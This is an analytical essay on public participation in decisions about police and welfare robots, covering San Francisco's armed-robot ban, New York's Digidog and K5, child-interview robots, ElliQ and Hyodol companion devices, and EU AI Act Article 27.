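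The timetable also helped, because the November vote was only the first reading and residents learned what the board had approved while it could still be changed. They also knew which politicians to persuade. Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) reports that pressure from activists led some board members to switch sides publicly, including Gordon Mar, who had grown uneasy about the precedent for other cities. In Oakland, police had dropped a similar plan in October within a week of a public outcry, according to EFF (2022).

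The San Francisco supervisors' leverage over the police has since weakened. 48 Hills (2024), a local news site critical of the police, reports that voters passed a measure letting the police use many new technologies without the supervisors' approval. State law still requires a yearly review of military-type equipment, but Supervisor Dean Preston said the 2023 review did not happen. In reply, the San Francisco Police Department (2024) accepted that any type of equipment not covered by the approved policy should have its own policy and go to the board.

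No later vote to lift the ban has come to light, but anyone relying on it should check the current wording. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2025) approved the annual equipment report by 11 votes to none in July 2025, and it approved the next one in 2026. By then the San Francisco Police Department had 17 ground robots. In 2025 it deployed only one type, a small robot called the Throwbot, which officers used seven times in high-risk operations and searches. The department reported no complaints or injuries.

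It also held two community meetings about the equipment, as part of a yearly invitation to comment, and received no public feedback at either. Residents may have been content, or may not have known about the meetings. By contrast, a specific proposal to let robots kill had earlier drawn a crowd that filled the steps of City Hall.

### New York's robot dog and subway patrol

New York residents pressured the police into giving up a robot without a vote, but they could not prevent its later return. The police leased Digidog, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in 2020. They ended the contract early in 2021 after complaints about militarised policing and the treatment of poor neighbourhoods, as an official quoted by CBS News acknowledged. The mayor's office called the robot "creepy" and "alienating".

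In April 2023 a new mayor, Eric Adams, brought back Digidog, the NYPD's robotic dog. He told reporters that he looked at "what's best for the city" and that Digidog could replace officers in entering a building where there was an armed suspect (Fortune, 2023). The police commissioner promised to introduce the new devices in "close collaboration with the people we serve" (PBS, *Robotic police dog 'Digidog' rejoins NYPD*, 2023).

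New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 could have produced such collaboration. It requires the police to publish a proposed policy at least 90 days before they use a new surveillance technology. The public then has 45 days to comment, and the commissioner must consider the comments but may reject them. If the police only add to an existing technology, they can publish an addendum without inviting comments.

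They did neither for the new Digidogs because they considered the robots covered by a 2021 policy on "situational awareness cameras". In a report published with the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), the city's police inspector general found that "camera" did not adequately describe Digidog and that it needed its own policy. The new robots had arms that could open doors and lift 11 kilograms, and one had, or could be fitted with, a laser scanner that maps rooms in three dimensions.

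An internal police guide of a page and a half prohibited arming the Digidog robot, but the public policy did not include the prohibition. Residents therefore could not know about the rule they would probably have cared about most, and the police could have dropped it without telling them. The public policy also claimed no known safety issues, while the manufacturer warned of broken bones and amputated fingers and advised against use in homes. The police deployed a Digidog inside a residential building in July 2023.

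The second robot, the Knightscope K5, was a 398-pound wheeled machine that patrolled the Times Square subway station from midnight to 6 a.m., always with a police officer beside it. It started in September 2023, and the police retired it in February 2024. Adams had announced that it would not record audio, but the police policy provided for keeping both video and sound for 30 days, and the inspector general considered the policy accurate.

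The Legal Aid Society (2023), which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, complained that the police should have proposed new policies and invited comments on them. After K5's patrols ended, the society again accused the police, in its *Statement in Response to Reporting* (2024), of failing to seek the community feedback that the law required. The inspector general supported the complaint about Digidog but thought an addendum was enough for K5, which would allow the police to put a patrol robot in one of the city's busiest stations without consulting the people who used it.

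| | San Francisco's armed robots | New York's Digidog, 2023 | New York's K5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Elected supervisors voted on a policy | Police relied on an old camera policy | Police published an addendum |
| Residents' chance to object | Between two public votes | After the announcement | After the announcement |
| Result | Ban on deadly force | Still in use in May 2024 | Pilot ended, with no published evaluation found |

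When the inspector general asked for K5's results, the police supplied only a deployment plan dated two weeks after the patrols began. Even a successful protest would therefore have left little evidence for the next debate about a patrol robot.

### Robots that question children

Children who may have suffered abuse or witnessed a crime often go along with what an adult suggests, so a careless question can put a false detail into a child's account. To avoid this, forensic interviewers are trained to follow protocols that favour open prompts and bar leading questions.

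Cindy Bethel of Mississippi State University has tested whether a robot could interview children. Mother Jones' *Kids Are Especially Tough to Interview About Abuse. Are Robots the Solution?* (2020) describes one experiment in which children met NAO, a small humanoid robot also used in dementia care. The robot introduced itself as Will and asked about life at school, while a forensic interviewer listened in another room and devised follow-up questions. More than half the children said they could confide in the robot in a way they could not with a human.

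Children's views on confiding may not match what they disclose. In *Using Robots to Interview Children About Bullying*, Bethel, Henkel and colleagues (2016) gave a spoken questionnaire to 60 children aged 8 to 12. A human interviewed half of them and a robot interviewed the other half. Nine children (15%) reported being bullied in the past month. Answers to the two interviewers showed few significant differences, but children were more likely to tell the robot that fellow students got teased about their looks.

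That difference is weak evidence for robots. A questionnaire with many items can easily produce one significant difference by chance. The researchers also had no independent record of how much teasing had happened, so the answers given to the robot may have been more honest or more exaggerated.

Other studies mainly confirm that children will talk to a robot. In *Robot-Mediated Interviews*, 21 children aged 7 to 9 each had one interview with an adult and one with the humanoid KASPAR about a recent event at school, and behaved very similarly in both. *User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy* (Henkel, Baugus and colleagues, 2019) draws on 142 forensic interviews about bullying, with children aged 8 to 17 and three different robots.

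Bethel's best-known claim, stated in the title of a 2013 paper by her team, is that human interviewers mislead eyewitnesses and robots do not. NHPR, New Hampshire's public radio station, summarised the research as suggesting that robots get more accurate statements. People may give less weight to a false detail when it comes from a machine. But this advantage matters mostly when the interviewer asks misleading questions, and a good protocol should already prevent those.

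### A protocol as a guardrail

If a girl has told the robot only that something happened at break, "Tell me what happened at break" is an open question, while "Did Sam push you?" is leading because she has mentioned neither Sam nor a push.

Software could enforce part of this rule by comparing each question with the transcript before the robot speaks and holding back any that introduces a person or an act the child has not mentioned. The rule is easier to check than a norm such as "respect autonomy", and a defence lawyer can check it again later against the transcript. The software would miss other kinds of pressure, such as repeating a question until the child decides that her first answer must have been wrong. In Bethel's set-up, a trained interviewer devised the follow-up questions and could watch for this.

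A child may not know that an adult in the next room is operating the robot, a problem that also arises in dementia care. A ban on leading questions does not address this, and the operator may also have to pass on what the child says. Henkel and Bethel, who had trained in forensic interview protocols, called in *A Robot Forensic Interviewer* (2016) for a discussion of when it is appropriate for robots to gather such sensitive information. The interviewer should tell the child who else can hear the conversation, even if the child then says less. The published summaries of these experiments do not mention children or families helping to decide such rules, although teenagers who have been through forensic interviews could contribute a good deal.

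### The case for refusing to build

Some roboticists think that engineers should not help the police at all. Williams and Haring (2023), in *No Justice, No Robots*, make the argument about the United States in four steps:

1. A roboticist who works with the police takes several risks. The police may misuse the robot, the partnership may make them look more legitimate, and it may put off students from heavily policed groups who might have joined the field.
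2. It is rational to take these risks only with good reason to trust the individual officer, the department and policing as an institution.
3. American policing does not deserve that trust. Williams and Haring cite its roots in slave patrols, the financial incentives behind mass drug arrests, and weak accountability. In Los Angeles, for example, only 5% of civilian complaints against the police succeeded.
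4. Roboticists should therefore refuse to collaborate, however decent the officer or useful the robot.

The fourth step applies even to robots used for bomb disposal and interviews with child witnesses. Williams and Haring accept that these uses are beneficial, but argue that they bring the police money and legitimacy. They want other institutions, such as social services, to take over these tasks. According to his research group, MIRRORLab, Williams's 2025 book *Degrees of Freedom* also connects robot design with abolitionist movements.

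The San Francisco case supports Williams and Haring's worry that good uses of robots can turn bad. Police there wanted permission to kill with the robots they used to assess bombs, and a change of policy would have been enough to allow it. But the case also weakens Williams and Haring's claim that roboticists have unusual power because robots are built for special purposes. By their own account, the Pentagon had passed about 700 robots to police forces by 2016. New York bought or leased its machines from companies, and a professor's refusal would not have prevented any of this.

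The strongest reply is that refusal also harms people. If engineers stop improving bomb robots, somebody has to approach the bomb, and the people living nearby may belong to the same communities that Williams and Haring want to protect. Child interviews could move to social services fairly easily, since much of the expertise is in child protection, but few cities now have anyone other than the police or the army to dispose of a bomb. The reply therefore justifies work on bomb-disposal robots until another body can take over disposal, preferably under a contract that bars weapons. It gives little support to work on patrol robots, whose benefit New York never demonstrated, and none to work on armed robots.

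Defenders of collaboration also say that engineers who take part can insist on limits. In San Francisco, however, the ban came from residents and politicians.

### Must participation include the power to say no?

Williams and Haring ask reviewers of research with the police to demand evidence of participatory design and of approval by the communities where the robot would be used. For that approval to be real, the communities must also have been able to refuse the robot.

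There is a stronger reason for a collective veto in policing than in most settings. A care home resident can send a robot away, but a suspect can't, so the only effective refusal has to come earlier and from other people. Three American cities faced such decisions in 2026:

- **San Diego** approved a donated armoured vehicle that police can operate remotely, which has a claw for breaching walls. Garrick, in *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT*, reports that the city's Privacy Advisory Board had backed it, and that one council member would otherwise have voted no.
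- **Minneapolis** rejected a 75-day trial of police drones in July on a 6–6 vote, after residents had packed City Hall, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes down drone pilot program for police department* (2026).
- **St. Paul** withdrew a request for $200,000 to expand its police drone programme in September, amid concerns from residents and council members, according to MPR News' *St. Paul City Council pulls grant request for police drone expansion* (2026).

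All three councils could have said no, but this does not show that the right people influenced them. The Minneapolis trial was meant to speed up emergency response in one part of the city, where the median response time was nearly eight minutes. Some people waiting for help there may have wanted the drones but had no time to attend a meeting. A council should therefore separately ask people in the neighbourhoods where police would use the machine what they think, including people the police have stopped or arrested.

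As in a care home, some rights should not depend on a vote. A defendant must be able to challenge evidence and speak privately with a lawyer, so the duties in the table must apply whatever the majority approves.

Participants may also reject the options they are offered. In *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) worked with practitioners of restorative justice, which aims to repair harm instead of punishing it, to design an AI system for the practitioners' own work. The system was software, not a robot, but its design began with people who wanted an alternative to prison.

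Prisoners have the least access to any of these processes. AB 481 also covers the San Francisco Sheriff's Office, which runs the city's jails, and the San Francisco Board of Supervisors approved additional equipment for the office in 2026 (*Military Equipment Use Policy and Additional Equipment Approval*). If the sheriff ever proposes a robot for the cells, the people held there, unlike other residents, will be unable to attend the board's public meeting. Before voting, the board could send independent visitors to ask for their views without guards present, and publish the answers without names.

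## Robots in welfare services

People who depend on public help, unlike prisoners, can usually refuse a robot, but they may not know what else they would be refusing. Suppose a council offers a companion robot to a woman whom a home carer visits four times a week. The council chose the robot and also decides how many visits she gets, and she cannot transfer her entitlement to another council. If she refuses the robot, the council may record on her file that she declined support. If she accepts it, the council may decide at her next review that she is less isolated and cut a visit.

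Robots that do housework can also reduce a recipient's contact with staff. Several Danish municipalities have supplied robot vacuum cleaners to people who receive home help, so that staff no longer need to vacuum. The robot may clean the floor just as well, but a home helper might also have noticed that the fridge was empty. A recipient's agreement to use a robot is good evidence of what she wants only if the rest of her help does not depend on it. An agency should therefore promise in writing that the robot will add to her existing services and that she can return it without losing any of them.

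Several older people interviewed for *Design of Robotic Care* (Čaić, Holmlid and colleagues, 2022) expected a robot to take over their carers' tasks and leave them with fewer visits. The researchers interviewed 20 older adults, nine relatives or friends who cared for them and seven professional carers. Each drew a map of the people involved in the older person's care, then drew it again with an imaginary robot added. One older person said the robot would affect contact with everyone on the map, "because they are less needed". A professional carer thought that a man would ring his neighbour less often once he had a robot, because the robot would be more reliable.

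The professional carers said they were not afraid of losing their jobs, but in their drawings they did not place the robot close to the older person. Čaić and colleagues conclude that the carers gave the answers they thought desirable and were more reluctant than they admitted. That is possible, but a carer can feel secure in her job and still think that a robot should have only a minor role in an older person's life.

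### ElliQ in New York

ElliQ is a talking table-top robot that looks like a desk lamp with a screen beside it. It starts conversations, suggests exercises and games, and reminds people to take medicine. New York State's Office for the Aging has offered it free to isolated older people since 2022. The pilot gave robots to 800 people, according to *State lauds use of 'empathetic' robots in care of elderly* in The Altamont Enterprise, a local paper. The state has since placed 900, and about 300 people are waiting, according to CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely*.

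The agency says it still provides home visits and wellness programmes. If that remains true, a New Yorker who refuses an ElliQ loses little. The waiting list suggests that many people want one.

The agency's acting director told Fortune (2023) that 95% of ElliQ users reported feeling less lonely. This figure includes users who felt only slightly less lonely, so it does not mean that ElliQ reduced loneliness by 95%. That is the best-known claim about ElliQ, but nothing published supports it.

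Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, trace the figure to 107 users who had had the robot for at least 30 days. They also report a larger survey of users in several North American programmes, including some of the 107. Staff of Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, co-wrote the paper. The company's page, *The Results Are In*, gives a higher figure for what appears to be the same survey.

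| Claim about loneliness | Who reports it | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 80% agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot there | Broadbent and colleagues | 173 of the 278 users approached |
| The robot reduced loneliness for 95.9% | Intuition Robotics | 173 of 278 users |
| 95% felt less lonely | New York's Office for the Aging | 107 users in New York |

The gap between 80% and 95.9% may come from counting weaker agreement. In the paper, counting people who felt only "somewhat better" raises the share who reported an improvement in quality of life from 74% to 90%. Non-response matters even more. If 80% of the 173 respondents felt less lonely, that is about 138 people, or half of the 278 whom the company approached. The other half did not all stay lonely, but respondents had used the robot on more days than non-respondents, so they were probably more satisfied.

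ElliQ itself asked the survey questions. Many users in the early trials regarded it as a friend, so respondents may have found it awkward to say that it had not helped. The company calls the people it surveyed a "randomized group", which can mean at most that it chose at random whom to ask. It did not compare people given a robot with people given something else, so the survey cannot show how lonely users would have been without one. For example, a widow may feel better a year after her husband's death whether or not she has a robot.

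Broadbent and colleagues call for randomised trials, and Elizabeth Broadbent told The Robot Report that the next step was to give half the participants ElliQ and half something else. One such trial, Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, had already been registered outside the New York programme. Researchers planned to recruit 100 people aged 70 or over who lived alone, at sites in Canada and California. Half would get the robot for eight weeks while the others waited their turn. The trial enrolled 54 people and is listed as completed, but the registry entry contains no results.

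New York's waiting list offers the same opportunity. If the agency assigned the next robots by lottery and had a person interview everyone on the list before and after the robots were handed out, it would soon have a comparison group. It could also offer some of the people still waiting a weekly call from a volunteer, since the state already runs phone and visiting schemes and needs to know whether the robot works better than those schemes.

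### Who decides how ElliQ behaves

Intuition Robotics makes most of the decisions about how its companion robot, ElliQ, behaves. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman et al., 2026) analyses the company's code of AI ethics, which its founder first drafted in 2016, before there was a product. The company's chief executive and its product lead co-wrote the paper, so it is partly the company's account of itself. The code requires ElliQ to present itself honestly as a machine, encourage contact with other people and limit how often it approaches the user each day. The company also promises never to use the robot's relationship with the user to sell them anything more.

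About 200 users aged 62 to 97 tested ElliQ in California and Florida in 2018 and 2019, and the company used interviews, usage records and some video recordings to adjust how often it spoke up and what it offered. This is consultation on the four degrees of say set out earlier. For the public programmes, the company invites organisations to agree with it on goals, boundaries and intended outcomes, but recipients have no stated part in that agreement.

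Older users have more say once the robot is at home. If a daughter wants her mother to walk every morning, the robot ElliQ suggests the goal to the mother and promotes it only if she agrees. Health professionals can set some goals, such as medication instructions, if the mother has connected the robot to them. This division is sensible, but it does not settle what happens when she rejects a doctor's instruction.

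Some users found ElliQ's unprompted suggestions annoying. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* points out that the software is proprietary and that it is unclear how it learns, so the agency cannot easily find out why the robot makes a particular suggestion. The company also updates the software every three to four weeks. Government agencies reviewed ElliQ before they began their pilots, but they can learn little from a review of one version about the version a recipient has a year later.

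The robot's advertising also fits badly with the code. Berlinger and colleagues read the limit on daily approaches as a rejection of marketing that puts time with the robot above time with people. New York nevertheless publicised an average of 33.6 interactions a day. In *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026), the company announced 60 a day for a pilot in Washington State. Most of New York's interactions concerned wellbeing, and the user may have started many of them, but a count of interactions doesn't show whether the robot has encouraged a woman to phone her sister or whether she talks to it because nobody phones her.

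### What the robot records and passes on

ElliQ uses a camera and a microphone to determine when to speak. It keeps track of medicines, asks how people feel and can notify a caregiver if a user is unwell. Its maker has also designed a weekly summary that patients can share with their doctors. New York's agency can send health and emergency messages through the device.

Greg Olsen, the agency's director, told CBS News that the agency checks that its partners collect no personal or medical information. That is hard to reconcile with a robot that tracks someone's medication. He may have meant official medical records, but a recipient could reasonably think he meant that nobody stores what she says about her health.

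The terms of consent are also unclear. In its code, the company promises to share data only with "explicit and specific permission" and to make sure the user understands that permission. Broadbent and colleagues report that, for the published survey, users consented to data sharing with partners by accepting the privacy policy and terms of service. Accepting general terms to get a free robot is not specific permission, and it is weak evidence that the user understood them. An agency could require separate consent for each recipient of the data, and ElliQ could ask for it aloud every few months.

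Nothing in the published accounts suggests that New York uses ElliQ's data to decide who gets help. The agency should still prohibit this use in its contract, because it would be tempting to end someone's visits if the data showed they were cheerful in the mornings.

### From a pilot to a public benefit

In March 2026 Washington became the first state to offer ElliQ through Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. It is available to people who receive certain long-term care services at home, including adults with physical, intellectual or developmental disabilities. Intuition Robotics says that ElliQ complements home care and reduces the strain caused by the shortage of carers. Both claims can be true for a while, but a state that cannot find enough carers will be tempted to use ElliQ as a replacement for home care.

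As evidence, the company cites a pilot in two rural counties, in which 95% of participants reported less loneliness and 100% found ElliQ useful for wellness. These results again rely on participants' own reports, and the pilot had no comparison group. The company had designed the robot's character for Americans born 65 to 100 years ago and tested it with people in their sixties and older. A 30-year-old man with a learning disability may want a different companion, or may need it to ask about consent in simpler words. Washington should involve people like him in setting up the programme, because the earlier users cannot represent them.

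### A doll that raises the alarm

South Korean local governments have given thousands of older people who live alone a soft doll called Hyodol. It looks like a small child, talks like a grandchild, and reminds its owner to eat and take medicine. Sensors detect touch and movement, and the system can alert a welfare worker or relative if there is no movement for a long time. The manufacturer designs the doll's character and the local government chooses the doll, so the recipient's main choice is whether to keep it.

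The alarm serves a clear public purpose in a country worried about people dying alone and lying undiscovered. It may work even if the doll does nothing for loneliness, so officials should judge the two functions separately. For the alarm, they need to know how many emergencies it detected, how many it missed and how often it sent a worker out for no reason, for example because the owner was staying with family. To measure the effect on loneliness or depression, they need a comparison group without the doll. Surveying recipients before and after they get the doll would be the easiest study for a welfare office to run, but it could not separate the doll's effect from that of any extra visits by the workers who deliver it.

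A motion sensor on the wall could also raise the alarm. Someone who feels treated like a child when given a talking doll should be able to choose the sensor instead. If she has to accept a doll that acts as a grandchild in order to be found after a fall, her acceptance is weak evidence that she likes it.

### Robots for Brussels, designed without its residents

Welfare offices may also put robots at their own counters. The project "Robots and the City" explored what robots could do for public services in Brussels. *Responsible Service Robots* (van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's three workshops in October 2024. Participants listed problems in areas such as mobility, wellbeing and governance in the first workshop, developed ideas in the second and built cardboard prototypes in the third.

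One prototype was an assistant for municipal help desks. It would translate between citizens and clerks, help with forms, and tell people about their rights and the benefits they could claim. Participants wanted its height to be adjustable so that everyone could use it at eye level. They also asked for simple robots that tackle the cause of a problem and are accessible to all.

These are good aims. However, of the 40 participants, 20 were civil servants, 14 came from industry and six were academics. Most presumably live in or near Brussels, and some may have claimed a benefit, but the project did not recruit anyone as a resident or a claimant. The first workshop was still called "Citizen Needs in the Smart City", and the paper describes its approach as involving citizens.

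Residents' absence from the workshops matters much less for findings about the officials' own work than for findings about the help desk. Civil servants know that unclear law delays projects, and their worries about robots replacing jobs are first-hand evidence. At the help desk, however, a clerk may see a language barrier when the claimant understands the form but fears what the office will do with her answers. She might prefer a human interpreter bound to confidentiality, or want to know whether the robot keeps a recording that could be used against her in an appeal. The workshops show what professionals think residents need, so the city would have to ask residents before treating the help-desk robot as a solution.

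Van der Schoor and colleagues recommend including community groups and suggest citizen juries, an approach more inclusive than their own sample. They also recognise that some of the problems did not require a robot. When they discuss who was missing, they mention the people who mine the materials and dispose of the waste but overlook the residents.

They also noticed that participants became keener on robots while building their prototypes, and suggest that involvement makes people more familiar with robots and so more accepting of them. This may be true, but it is a poor reason to hold workshops, because making officials keener on robots without testing the idea on claimants could make a bad purchase more likely.

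### A café where disabled people run the robots

At a café in Tokyo called DAWN, people with severe disabilities work as waiters from home. They operate OriHime robots, which let them see the room and speak to customers. Some have a disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses the body, and can control a robot by moving their eyes. OryLab, which makes the robots, opened the café in 2021 after several temporary trials.

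Unlike in the programmes described so far, where someone else decides what a machine will say to the recipient, here the affected person operates the robot and decides what it says to other people. If a customer asks an awkward question, the operator can joke, change the subject or answer it, and no engineer has to anticipate her choice. The customers also know that they are talking to a person, which avoids the problem of hidden operators in dementia care.

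Operating a robot does not give a worker control over the conditions under which it operates, because the company designs the machines and, as the employer, has power over shifts and pay. Under welfare rules, a wage may also reduce a worker's disability benefit or affect her paid care. A government that wanted to copy the café would have to settle those rules with disabled workers before it bought robots. The model would not suit everyone, since a person who is lonely and exhausted may need a visitor more than a job.

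### What EU law asks of a public body

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk AI systems. The assessment must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, as well as whom it is likely to affect and what harm it could do. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. The organisation must then notify the market surveillance authority.

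The duty covers a welfare robot if its software is meant for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, other than critical infrastructure. The listed uses include deciding who qualifies for public benefits and services, deciding whether to reduce or withdraw them, and recognising emotions from biometric data such as a face or a voice.

| What the robot's AI does | Does Article 27 apply? |
|---|---|
| Chats and reminds a person to take medicine | Probably not |
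| Infers sadness from her face or tone of voice | Probably |
| Assesses her needs so that the city can set her hours of home help | Yes |
| Controls a lifting arm, and is high-risk only as part of a regulated product | No |

The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do only a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts systems that profile people. Article 27 would therefore probably apply to the Brussels help-desk robot if it assessed whether someone qualified for a benefit, but not if it only translated forms. A companion robot that talks to an isolated woman thirty times a day could require no assessment, although it may affect her life more than the form does.

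Article 27 does not require anyone to consult the people affected. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duty, says organisations could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, goes somewhat further. If processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the organisation must assess its impact and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people whose data it uses or their representatives. A city can still decide that consulting them is not appropriate, but it should have to explain why.

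Consent may not protect recipients much either. Van der Schoor and colleagues expect a city to justify its robots' cameras mainly by public interest, which does not require each person's agreement. Health data need a further justification, so public interest alone would not let a companion robot record someone's illnesses.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The December 2027 date therefore applies to Article 27. A city should check the amended text before relying on the 2024 wording.

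A city is free to do the assessment earlier, or to do one for a companion robot that the law doesn't cover. The city could start with people who refused or returned a robot, since a survey conducted by the robot won't reach them.
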